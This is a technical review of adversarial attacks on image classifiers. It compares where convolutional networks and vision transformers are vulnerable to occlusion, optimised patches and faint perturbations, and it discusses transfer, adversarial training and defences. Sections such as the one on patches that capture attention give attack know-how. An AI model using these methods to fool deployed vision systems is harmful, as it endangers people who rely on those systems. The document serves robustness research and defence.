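Different classifiers learn from the same photographs and labels, so they should come to rely on the same parts of an object. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack based on this assumption. The attack traces the score of a class back through the network to produce a heat map of how much each pixel contributed. (The paper calls this "attention", but it is unrelated to a transformer's self-attention.) It then adds a faint perturbation to the image to damage the heat map. If different models have similar heat maps, a perturbation that damages one model's map should also damage the others'.

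Heat maps of three photographs are similar across VGG-19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, all convolutional networks. These examples can make it plausible that different architectures share weak places, but they can't show how much the maps overlap in general or whether transformers have similar ones.

The attack's results are only indirect evidence. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled seven other convolutional networks on 41% to 79% of images, which was 11 to 17 points more than a standard gradient attack achieved. But Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the attack, and the version that most directly changes where the heat map is concentrated gained at most 9 points and nothing on DenseNet-121. A more successful version minimises

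$$\log \|h(x, y)\|_1 - \log \|h(x, y_{\text{second}})\|_1$$

where $y_{\text{second}}$ is the class with the second-highest probability. Each norm adds up a map's values over the whole image, so it stays the same if those values move elsewhere. The improvement in transfer therefore doesn't depend on the models having their important pixels in the same places.

Jiang and colleagues' exchange of regions between models is better evidence because it measures the harm directly, and its results for DeiT-S suggest partial overlap. (Maps of sensitivity to faint perturbations are another way to compare models, but they need not match maps of sensitivity to occlusion.)

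### Padding and blind spots

Convolutional networks can also have weak places unrelated to the object. A 3 by 3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge of the image needs values from outside it, and most networks fill in zeros (zero padding). Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, studied the effect in a traffic-light detector built on MobileNet, a small convolutional network.

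When the detector was given an image of all zeros, the first layer's output was uniform because the padding was also zeros. But each layer adds learned constants, so the second layer received non-zero values surrounded by zeros, and its output differed in a border one pixel wide. The disturbance grew wider with every layer, and around the eighth it began to spread inwards as visible lines.

These lines raised the detector's "background" score in a band near the top of the frame. A clearly visible traffic light in this band scored only 7%, but it scored highly when Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down. Retraining with mirrored image values instead of zeros raised the detector's average precision from 49.6% to 57%, counting a detection as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of their combined area.

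The usual image size makes the padding uneven in ResNets. Adding one zero on each side of a row of 224 values gives 226. A 3-wide filter that moves two steps at a time produces 112 outputs and covers only

$$2 \times (112 - 1) + 3 = 225$$

of them. The zero at the right-hand end is never used, and the same happens at the bottom, so the filters meet padding mainly at the left and top. This recurs at all five stages where a ResNet shrinks its maps. VGG shrinks its maps with 2 by 2 pooling and no padding at those stages, so a 224-pixel image fits exactly. With 225-pixel images, the ResNets' filters became much more symmetrical and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%.

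Two convolutional networks could have different weak places near the image's borders because they shrink their feature maps slightly differently. ViT does not have this problem because it cuts the image into squares that fit exactly. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), between 1% and 3% of a network's complexity goes into responding to the image's borders, and most networks with fixed padding probably contain neurons that do this.

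If a network already fails to respond to objects in some band of the image, covering that band should have little effect, so a blind spot would appear on a vulnerability map as a place where occlusion does unusually little harm. The network would have to rely more on what lies outside the band, and occlusion there could do more harm than usual. Alsallakh and colleagues demonstrated blind spots in a detector, which must make a decision at every position. They expect ImageNet classification to be less sensitive to unequal treatment of the edges, because most objects lie away from them.

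### A weakness at the centre of the frame

Gu and colleagues found a larger difference between the families when they optimised a 16-pixel patch at each position in turn. The patch succeeded most often around the centre of the image on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but about equally often everywhere on DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S.

ImageNet's objects tend to be in the middle of the image, so the ResNets' central weakness could simply reflect where the objects are. To test this, Gu and colleagues selected images with the main object in a corner. ResNet-18 was still weakest at the centre. On images with the object exactly in the middle, DeiT-Ti's success rates remained even. The central weakness therefore depends on position in the image rather than on the object's location, and these results are the clearest evidence that the two families can have different weak places.

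Gu and colleagues suggest that a pixel in the centre affects more of a ResNet's neurons than one in a corner. Alsallakh and colleagues' analysis of padding partly supports this. In a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs and a corner pixel to four, and the difference compounds over the layers. But this mainly reduces the influence of pixels near the edges, so it explains weak effects in the corners better than a peak in the middle. Training could also contribute, because the network learned from photographs with objects in the centre, even when the test images are chosen to have objects in the corners. DeiT learned from the same photographs, though, and its map is even.

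These maps are for optimised textures. A plain square in an empty corner would hide nothing important from DeiT, so DeiT's map for occlusion is probably less even.

### Alignment with the token grid

DeiT's weakness is spread evenly over the 196 squares of its grid, but a patch's exact alignment with that grid matters a great deal. Gu and colleagues moved patches they had already optimised, without optimising them again for the new position. The table shows how often the moved patches still fooled the model.

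| Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels along the same axis | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels along the same axis | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 0.35% | 4.97% | 0.49% | 21.23% |

This happens because the transformer's first step multiplies the pixels of each 16 by 16 square by a fixed set of weights, with a separate weight for each place in the square. The optimiser fits the patch's pixels to these weights. If the patch moves by one pixel, nearly every pixel is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead, and one row or column of the patch falls into the next square. If the patch moves by exactly 16 pixels, each pixel keeps the same weight and only the code for the square's position changes.

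Gu and colleagues call the patches that moved by whole squares "highly effective". These patches did better than those shifted by one pixel, but their 8.43% success rate is far below the 61.5% that DeiT-S patches reached in their original positions. Patches 112 pixels wide show the same pattern. On DeiT-S, they succeeded on 34.5% of images after a 16-pixel shift and about 5% after a 4-pixel shift, while the rate on ResNet-50 was about 6% for both.

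Alignment matters much more when an attacker has to move a finished patch than when the attacker can optimise it in place. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random, unaligned positions, their attacks on DeiT-S still succeeded 47.9% of the time, against 61.5% with alignment. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) is an attempt to make patches that work without alignment, because a patch in a real scene will seldom line up with the grid.

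With plain occlusion, the effect of alignment may be the reverse. A grey square has no fine texture for misalignment to disrupt. A 16-pixel-wide square that is aligned replaces one token completely, while one misaligned in both directions partly covers four tokens and adds an edge to each. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that a partly covered token can do more harm than a missing one. If so, the misaligned square would be more harmful, and a transformer could be vulnerable to occlusion at a position where it resists a patch.

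### How a patch captures attention

A patch in a far corner can affect DeiT because every token can draw on every other token directly. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how an attacker can exploit this. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on the product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key:

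$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. Token $i$ then takes the average of all the values, using these weights.

An attacker who controls the pixels of one square controls its key. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, with the keys in a separate group further away. If the attacker moves one key towards the queries, its product with nearly all of them rises. Because the softmax is exponential, a moderate rise is enough to give that key a dominant weight. With 197 tokens and equal products, each token gets a weight of 0.5%. If one token's scaled product is 5 higher than the others, its weight becomes 43%, and if it is 8 higher, 94%. Most tokens then receive mainly the attacked square's value instead of information about the object.

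Training makes this easier because it greatly enlarges the weights that produce queries and keys. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest factor by which these weights can stretch an input rises from 0.8 at random initialisation to 61 after training. Ordinary gradient attacks tend not to exploit this, since the gradient through the attention weights is typically about twenty times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack that rewards a large product between the patch's key and the queries. One version targets only the class token's query.

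They placed a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Random search for a texture | 70.8% | 49.8% | 57.3% |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| The same, with a term for the class token's attention | not applicable | 0.1% | 13.1% |

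A corner patch harms the transformers far more than it harms ResNet-50. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a patch in the centre might harm ResNet-50 more than one in the corner, which fits the central weakness that Gu and colleagues found. Comparing the two families at a single patch position can therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between them.

The attention term adds only 3 or 4 points to the strongest ordinary attack, so this table alone doesn't show how much of the harm comes from captured attention. Gu and colleagues' comparisons are better evidence of its role. They tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into squares as ViT does but has no attention, and a single patch caused it to misclassify 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Swin was also about as robust as the convolutional networks, probably because its small, shifting attention windows keep one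 patch from dominating the whole image. Attention capture is therefore a weakness of transformers with attention across the whole image, so it doesn't distinguish transformers in general from convolutional networks.

Plain occlusion is unlikely to exploit this weakness as much as optimised patches do. With a single-colour square, an attacker can choose only the position and colour, which gives little control over the key. The coloured strokes in Gupta and colleagues' attack give somewhat more control. The difference between ResNet and DeiT may therefore be much larger under optimised patches than under occlusion.

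### Averaging as a possible common cause

Many classifiers from both families end as ResNet-50 does, by averaging their final features over all positions before computing the logits. This shared step, called global average pooling, could make them fail in a similar way. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that, when the last layer is linear, one can also compute logits at each position first and average them afterwards. For a 7 by 7 grid,

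$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{u,v} z_c(u,v)$$

where $z_c(u,v)$ is the local logit for class $c$. The result is exactly the same, but the local logits show which class each part of the grid supports.

Karjauv examined five pretrained classifiers in this way. In the table, "object found" means that the true class is the top prediction in at least one grid cell overlapping the object's bounding box. ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, has no bounding boxes, so a correct top prediction in any cell counts.

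| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Object found | ImageNet-A accuracy | True class in any cell, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4% | 93.7% | 3.8% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 94.3% | 7.2% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7% | 94.7% | 17.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin-B | 83.1% | 94.2% | 18.0% | 51.1% |
| MaxViT-B (mixes convolution and attention) | 84.7% | 94.8% | 23.3% | 56.9% |

Correct local evidence thus often remains when the overall prediction is wrong. The test is lenient, however, because a grid can contain up to 49 different predictions and only one has to be correct. On ordinary ImageNet images, the models' top five overall predictions include the true class about as often as the grid does. The ImageNet-A results are stronger evidence because the grid includes the true class more often than the top five predictions do (38.9% against 24.8% for ResNet-50).

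Karjauv did not test occlusions found by search, but an example shows how averaging could make a model vulnerable to them. Let each cell's margin be the true class's local logit minus that of its main rival. Suppose ten cells on the object have a margin of 20 and the other 39 have a margin of −2. The average is (200 − 78)/49 = 2.5, so the answer is right. If an occlusion reduces six of the ten cells to −2, the average becomes (80 − 90)/49 = −0.2 and the answer is wrong, although four cells still strongly support the true class. Any network that averages has this weakness, which could help explain why different networks are susceptible to occlusion. Their weak places may still differ, because the cells that carry the strong evidence can vary from one network to another.

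The local logits also differ between the families. In Swin and MaxViT, at least one background cell gives the true class on about 90% of images, compared with 35% for ResNet-50 and 55% for ConvNeXt. When Karjauv covered the object, the rate fell to 36% for Swin, 38% for MaxViT, 29% for ResNet-50 and 35% for ConvNeXt. Attention evidently spreads information about the object to the rest of the grid, so covering the object can weaken the evidence in cells far from it.

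Swin, MaxViT and a ViT all get some of their evidence from an object's surroundings. With the object covered, each still predicts "basketball" from background cells on at least 96% of the basketball images, apparently because of the players and the court. For such classes, a shared weak place could lie outside the labelled object.

Covering an object can also make a network predict that object. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50's cells on the web predicted "spider web", but several changed to "garden spider" when a mask covered the spider. They changed in the same way when Karjauv applied the same mask after a generative model had removed the spider, and the mask's colour made no difference, so the mask itself must have caused the change in this photograph. An occlusion map of a convolutional network can therefore understate how much the network depends on what the mask covers.

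Averaging cannot be the only common cause, because some of the classifiers that fail under searched strokes don't use it. VGG-16 passes its final feature maps to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position, and the standard ViT-B/16 classifies the image from the class token.

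## Transfer of faint perturbations, and the effect of adversarial training

Researchers have tested the transfer of faint perturbations between classifiers far more often than the transfer of occlusions. A faint perturbation transfers when two models share sensitive directions, meaning that the same pattern of small changes in pixel values pushes both towards an error, whereas an occlusion transfers when they share weak places, meaning that hiding the same part of the picture harms both.

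An approximation for small changes makes the difference precise. Let $g^A$ and $g^B$ be the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the image. The simplest attack on A moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of A's gradient, and B's loss then changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g^A_i)\, g^B_i$$

This sum uses only the signs of A's gradient, so it doesn't depend on where in the image A is most sensitive. Suppose both models depend almost entirely on a dog's face, but their gradients there have the same sign at only half of the pixels. The terms roughly cancel and the perturbation hardly affects B, although a grey square over the face might fool both models. Now suppose A depends on the face and B on the flank. If A's gradient on the flank is tiny but has the right signs, the perturbation can fool B, while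 a grey square placed to fool A would cover the face and miss the flank. High or low transfer of faint perturbations therefore isn't strong evidence about whether two models are weak in the same places.

### From universal perturbations to transformers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single universal perturbation, added to every photograph regardless of where the object was, also fooled networks besides the one it was computed for. This shows how networks can be vulnerable to the same perturbation direction without being weak in the same places in the image. All of the networks were convolutional, so the experiment did not test transformers.

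*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested vision transformers (ViTs) with perturbations fitted to each image and limited in size to about 16/255. Its seven ImageNet models fall into three groups, which are ViTs, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer networks (BiT), or ResNets first trained on a larger collection of images. For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three gradient attacks on the source model and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. The table shows the results with a smaller model from each group as the source and a larger one as the target.

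| Source model | Target ViT-L/16 | Target BiT-R152x4 | Target ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 8.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transfer is generally low between groups of models and high within them. The split between convolutional networks and transformers explains only part of this pattern. Perturbations made on BiT-R50x1 rarely fool the larger BiT network, and they fool ResNet-152 about half as often as those made on ViT-B/16, even though BiT-R50x1 and ResNet-152 are both convolutional. Transfer also depends on direction. Perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, while those made on ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16 on 23.8%.

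All seven models misclassified every test image when attacked directly with repeated gradient steps. As with searched occlusions, all the models are susceptible, but attacks made against one model transfer only partially to the others.

Mahmood and colleagues also looked for perturbations that fool both families at once. Their attack follows a weighted sum of the gradients of a convolutional network $k$ and a transformer $v$:

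$$G = \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

The weights $\alpha$ balance the two models, and $\phi_v$ maps how much self-attention the transformer gives to each part of the image. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time against a system that picks either ViT-L/16 or BiT-R152x4 at random for each image. That figure is in effect an average over the two models, so at least 2 × 91.8 − 100 = 83.6% of the perturbed images should fool both. Yet perturbations made on the ViT alone fooled BiT-R152x4 on only 26.3% of images. Evidently, most images have a perturbation that fools both models, but an attack on one model usually doesn't find it. The same could be true of occlusions.

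### Attacks designed to transfer

Repeated gradient steps tend to fit a perturbation to details that only the source model has. Several groups have designed attacks to avoid this, and these attacks transfer between the families much more often.

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, replace the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a black image $b$ to the photograph $x$:

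$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \xi (x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\xi$$

If the score $f$ were linear in the pixels, $\mathrm{IG}_i$ would equal the drop in score from blacking out pixel $i$, so integrated gradients come closer to occlusion sensitivity than ordinary gradients do. The attack accumulates integrated gradients over 25 steps and moves each pixel value according to the sign of the total.

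With a limit of 16/255, perturbations made on VGG-19 fooled ViT-B on 48.8% of images, compared with 8.4% for a plain gradient attack. Perturbations made on DeiT-S fooled ConvNeXt on 68.2% of images, compared with 19.9% for the plain attack. Ma and colleagues also optimized each perturbation against both VGG-19 and DeiT-S, and these fooled ConvNeXt on 82.2% of images, more than perturbations made on either model alone. They chose test images that the source models classified correctly but did not check that the target models did too, so the targets' ordinary errors may inflate all these rates slightly.

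In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use transformers as the source models for their attack. They expect transformers trained on the same data to share a reliance on shape, so the attack strengthens an image's broad shapes relative to its fine texture. It also weakens gradients that seem specific to the source model. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it improved on the best earlier method, GNS-HFA, by an average of 7.2% on other transformers but only 2.3% on convolutional networks.

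Gao and colleagues describe a notable drop when earlier attacks move from transformers to convolutional targets, but not all their figures fit this. Perturbations made with GNS-HFA on Visformer-S, a transformer with convolutions built in, fooled five other transformers on 59% of images on average and four ordinary convolutional networks on 67%. Only the specially defended convolutional networks were fooled less often than the transformers, at rates of 34% to 49%. Perturbations made on a hybrid model may transfer unusually well to both families.

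### Large limits and general damage

Wang and colleagues say that high transfer rates at 16/255 may exaggerate how much classifiers share weaknesses. They took 500 images that every model in a comparison classified correctly and used a standard ResNet-50 to perturb them. At 4/255, a plain gradient attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but ConvNeXt-B on only 3.4%, ViT-B on 1.4% and Swin-B on 3.6%. The table gives average rates across those three target models for this attack and three specialised attacks.

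| Attack on ResNet-50 | Any wrong answer, 16/255 | Any wrong answer, 4/255 | A chosen wrong answer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| AWT (adjusts the source model's weights) | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA (targets internal features) | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS (transforms the input during the attack) | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Wang and colleagues argue that a large perturbation can disrupt a picture enough to harm any classifier, even if the classifiers share no sensitive directions. They therefore recommend testing with perturbations of 4/255. They also recommend targeted attacks, since general damage rarely produces one particular wrong class.

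The warning is reasonable, but Wang and colleagues' own figures show that size alone does little damage. The plain attack had the same limit of 16/255 and fooled the other models on only 6.2% of images. Most of OPS's 71.9% must therefore come from the pattern of the perturbation, which may follow directions the models share or may simply obscure objects more effectively. The paper reports no test with random noise of the same size. A more informative control would add the OPS perturbation made for one photograph to a different one, which would preserve its size and texture but not its fit to the image.

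With occlusion, the covered area corresponds to the limit $\varepsilon$, and general damage is a more serious problem than with faint perturbations. In the PatchMap tests, doubling the width of the randomly placed "plate" patch raised its success rate from 19% to 39%, so a transfer rate of 45% would be impressive for the smaller patch but nearly meaningless for the larger one. A strict transfer test would use the smallest covered area at which direct attacks still usually succeed.

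Reducing the occluded area can't entirely remove general damage, so every size still needs a comparison with random placement. Targeted tests are also less useful for plain occlusion, because a grey square may never make either model predict the chosen class, even if both are weak in exactly the same place.

### Sensitivity maps and their signs

To look for common weaknesses more directly, Wang and colleagues compare the models' gradients in what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the loss at value $i$ (one colour of one pixel), the map records

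$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |G_i| \le \tau \\ +1 & \text{if } G_i > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } G_i < -\tau \end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.00001. The similarity of two maps $L_A$ and $L_B$ is their cosine,

$$\operatorname{sim}(L_A, L_B) = \frac{L_A \cdot L_B}{\|L_A\|\,\|L_B\|}$$

averaged over 100 images. It came out near zero for pairs of standard models and for pairs of one standard and one adversarially trained model. Between adversarially trained models, it was positive for every pair, even when the architectures differed.

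It would be easy to read the first of these results as evidence that standard models are sensitive in different places. The signs in the maps rule out that reading. If each map marks the same number of values as sensitive, a share $o$ of them coincide, and the signs agree on a share $a$ of the coinciding values, then

$$\operatorname{sim}(L_A, L_B) = o\,(2a - 1)$$

Two models score zero if they are sensitive at exactly the same pixels ($o = 1$) but their signs agree only half the time ($a = 0.5$), and also if they have no sensitive pixels in common. A score near zero therefore shows that the models share few sensitive directions, but not whether they are sensitive at the same pixels.

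A positive score is more informative, since it requires both some overlap and better-than-chance agreement on the signs. But it doesn't determine how much of each there is, because a similarity of 0.2 could mean complete overlap with 60% agreement, or 20% overlap with complete agreement.

Dropping the signs wouldn't solve the problem, because unrelated maps could then look alike. If two models each mark a share $p$ of the values at random, their unsigned maps have an expected similarity of about $p$, and $p$ may be large for standard models, whose maps are broader and noisier than those of adversarially trained ones. A better comparison would average the size of the gradient over small squares and correlate those averages across the object. This would measure whether the models are sensitive in the same places, but only to small changes in the pixels, and the results would still need checking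 against actual occlusions.

One illustration suggests that standard models may be more alike in which image regions they are sensitive to than in which direction of perturbation affects them. Ma and colleagues show integrated gradients of a single photograph for ResNet-50, Inception-v4 and two small transformers, smoothed by averaging over noisy copies of the image. All four maps highlight roughly the same regions and little of the background. But this comparison is made by eye on one photograph, and the maps would also look similar if they merely picked out the object.

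### Adversarially trained classifiers at a small limit

If adversarial training aligns sensitive directions, perturbations should transfer better between adversarially trained models than between standard ones. Wang and colleagues tested four adversarially trained classifiers with a plain gradient attack at 4/255. In the table, the diagonal entries are direct attacks, and the numbers in brackets are the normalised transfer.

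| Source model | Target ResNet-50 | Target ConvNeXt-B | Target ViT-B | Target Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% (0.10) | 8.4% (0.20) | 3.6% (0.11) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% (0.21) | 14.2% | 7.4% (0.18) | 5.0% (0.15) |
| ViT-B | 7.4% (0.23) | 1.6% (0.11) | 42.0% | 5.4% (0.17) |
| Swin-B | 7.0% (0.22) | 2.2% (0.15) | 13.6% (0.32) | 32.4% |

The average transfer rate is 5.8%, but these models are hard to fool by any method. Swin-B's perturbations fool ViT-B on 13.6% of images and a direct attack fools it on 42.0%, so normalised transfer is 13.6/42.0, or about 0.32. Normalised transfer averages 0.18 over all twelve pairs. It averages 0.14 when the adversarially trained ResNet-50 attacks the other three adversarially trained models. The average for a standard ResNet-50 attacking the other three standard models would be about 0.03, assuming that direct attacks on them succeed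 nearly every time.

Transfer depends little on whether two networks belong to the same architecture family. Normalised transfer averages 0.16 between the two convolutional networks, 0.17 between a convolutional network and a transformer, and 0.25 between the two transformers. The last figure comes from a single pair, and some of the others come from very few images. For instance, the 1.4% transfer from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B is seven images out of 500.

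Sharing an architecture also does little to help perturbations transfer when the models are trained differently. Perturbations made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, while those from the three adversarially trained models of other designs fooled it on 6.8% to 7.4%. This comparison partly makes up for the missing noise test, because it shows that a perturbation of this size can be almost harmless to the target. The substitute is imperfect because standard models produce finer-grained perturbations, which an adversarially trained network may have learned to ignore.

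Wang and colleagues infer from a comparison with OPS that the transfer comes from the models' similarity and depends little on the attack's design. The transfer rate of OPS between the adversarially trained models averages 5.9%, almost the same as that of the plain attack. But OPS is much weaker than the plain attack when used directly on these models. It fools Swin-B on 8.4% of images, compared with 32.4% for the plain attack, though the perturbations it makes on Swin-B fool ViT-B on 13.8%. Since OPS transfers about as well despite far less success on the source model, the attack's design probably still matters.

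Another experiment suggests that architecture still matters after adversarial training. Wang and colleagues swapped the image-processing part of a system that answers questions about pictures. The three adversarially trained versions, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, all use the same large ViT design. At 4/255, perturbations made against FARE caused wrong answers from the SimCLIP version on 11.6% of images, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack, so normalised transfer was 0.91. The lowest value among the three was 0.43, still higher than for any pair of different classifiers. The task is different, and the systems also shared a language model, but the contrast with the classifiers' average of 0.18 is large. Perturbations from the standard version fooled the adversarially trained ones on at most 0.6% of images.

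The highest rates in the study are for purifiers, programs that clean an image before passing it to a classifier. Perturbations made through one purifier succeeded against eight others and an undefended classifier on 80.4% of images on average. However, every purifier passed its images to the same standard ResNet-50, so this result is not evidence about whether different classifiers share weaknesses.

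### Adversarially trained classifiers at a large limit

In a larger study, *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report much stronger transfer. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with perturbations limited to 2/255, using a method that saves computation by reusing each batch of images to update the perturbations and the weights together. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For these tests, they perturbed 2,000 images with Ma and colleagues' attack at 16/255, eight times the training limit.

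Awad and colleagues report that the target models' accuracy on the perturbed images averages 32.88% when the source and target models are both standard, and 13.16% when both are adversarially trained. Part of this gap existed before the attack, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The table compares accuracies before and after the attack.

| Source model | Target model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
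|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

If the adversarially trained targets had lost the same 58% of their accuracy as the standard ones, they would have ended at 27.0%. Their lower initial accuracy therefore explains about 6 of the 20 points between 32.88% and 13.16%, or roughly 30% of the gap. The rest is because they lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack.

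Comparing two sources on the same targets avoids the problem. Adversarially trained targets are 35 points less accurate on perturbations from adversarially trained sources than on those from standard sources. On standard targets, the advantage of adversarially trained sources is only 6 points, and it disappears for some pairs of closely related networks. Perturbations from a standard DenseNet-121 reduce the standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while those from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduce it to 11.95%. Related standard networks seem to share some sensitive directions that adversarial training removes.

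Awad and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't depend on architecture. Adversarially trained pairs do show more transfer in every combination of families, but the difference between the families remains in the full results. The next table groups these results by family and again gives the share of accuracy lost.

| Source and target families | Both standard | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
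| Convolutional to convolutional | 65% | 86% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 47% | 63% |
| Transformer to transformer | 60% | 90% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 37% | 72% |

For either kind of target, a source from the same family does 18 to 23 points more harm than one from the other family, with or without adversarial training. The transformer rows depend on one source, ViT-Tiny, and one target, ViT-B/16, so they may not hold for DeiT or Swin. (The text of the paper gives an accuracy of 11.95% for the adversarially trained transformer pair. Its full results give 6.90%, which is the figure consistent with the overall average.)

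These losses look far larger than the 5.8% average transfer that Wang and colleagues found, but most of the difference probably comes from the test conditions. When they raised their perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255, average transfer between adversarially trained models rose to 37.2% with the plain attack and 48.5% with OPS. The models in the larger study are also much easier to fool. Under a direct attack at 4/255, the accuracy of its adversarially trained ResNet-50 falls from 60.6% to 13.2%, a loss of 78%, while Wang and colleagues' version fails on 32.2% of images. The 80% loss therefore measures transfer between weakly defended models under very large perturbations and is not a typical rate for adversarially trained classifiers.

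The adversarially trained targets lost only 25% of their accuracy to perturbations from standard sources, made with the same 16/255 limit and the same attack, so size alone can't explain the 80% loss. General damage could still be an explanation if the pattern of the perturbations matters, as it may for OPS. If adversarially trained sources produce perturbations that disrupt the visible shape of an object, many classifiers will fail on them without sharing any unusual weakness.

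Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They computed integrated gradients for a photograph of an ostrich and found that the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. They suggest that adversarially trained networks converge on parts of the object that are meaningful to people, so a perturbation aimed at those parts harms many of these networks. Unlike the transfer rates, this explanation concerns which parts of the image matter. If it holds for other images, occlusions found by searching on one adversarially trained network should fool another more often than random strokes on the object would, and they should transfer more often than occlusions do between standard networks.

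## What shared and separate weaknesses mean for defence

Replacing one architecture with another does little to stop an attacker who can query the new model. The search by Gupta and colleagues succeeded on at least 95% of images for each of seven undefended classifiers, so the attacker can run it again on the new model. A new architecture helps mainly when the attacker prepared the occlusion on the old model and can't test it on the new one.

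### Combining unlike models

If an occlusion that fools a convolutional network rarely fools a transformer, a system that uses both should resist it more often than either would alone. The system can average the two models' probabilities, pick one model at random for each image, or give no answer when they disagree.

Mahmood and colleagues proposed such combinations because faint perturbations transferred poorly between their groups of models. In their results, the benefit shrinks quickly as the attacker learns more. The table gives attack success rates against a system that picks at random between ViT-L/16, a transformer, and BiT-R152x4, a convolutional network.

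| What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only a ResNet-50, which is not in the system | 22% |
| Only a ViT-B/16, which is not in the system | 58% |
| Full access to ViT-L/16 but not to BiT-R152x4 | 63% |
| Full access to both models | 92% |

The first three rates are averages of the transfer rates to the two members, and Mahmood and colleagues measured the last directly. The combination protects well against an attacker with only a ResNet-50, but an attacker with a model closely related to one member succeeds more than half the time. An attacker with access to both models can follow their combined gradient, so the low transfer between them hardly matters.

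Gupta and colleagues attacked each network separately, so their results don't show how well a mixed system would resist occlusion. But an attacker can defeat a system of two models by covering the weak places of both. If covering one square of the image fools model A and covering a different square fools model B, covering both squares will usually fool both models. Combining two unlike models therefore roughly doubles the area the attacker needs to cover, which may not be much of an obstacle. The search typically fooled VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 after about seven strokes each, and fourteen strokes cover only 1.3% of the image. An attacker who can query the combined system doesn't need to know which places matter to which model, because a search that lowers the average probability will find them.

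A system that gives no answer when its two models disagree is harder to fool, since both must give the same wrong label. An attacker can still stop it from answering by fooling one model, which may be harmful enough if nobody is available to check the image. Adversarial training may reduce the benefit of combining architectures, because it makes their sensitivities to faint perturbations more alike.

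### Why the weak places can't simply be masked

Blanking out a classifier's known weak places before it classifies an image would help the attacker by hiding evidence for the right class, because most of the worst positions in PatchMap's example maps lie on the object, where that evidence is. The weak places also vary with the image and the patch's texture, so the defender would have to find them again for every image.

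A simpler defence is to shift each image at random by a pixel or two. This should stop many optimised patches, because Gu and colleagues found that they rarely work after a shift of even one pixel. However, an attacker who expected the shift could optimise a patch to withstand it. Shifting would also do little against plain occlusion, which has no texture to disrupt.

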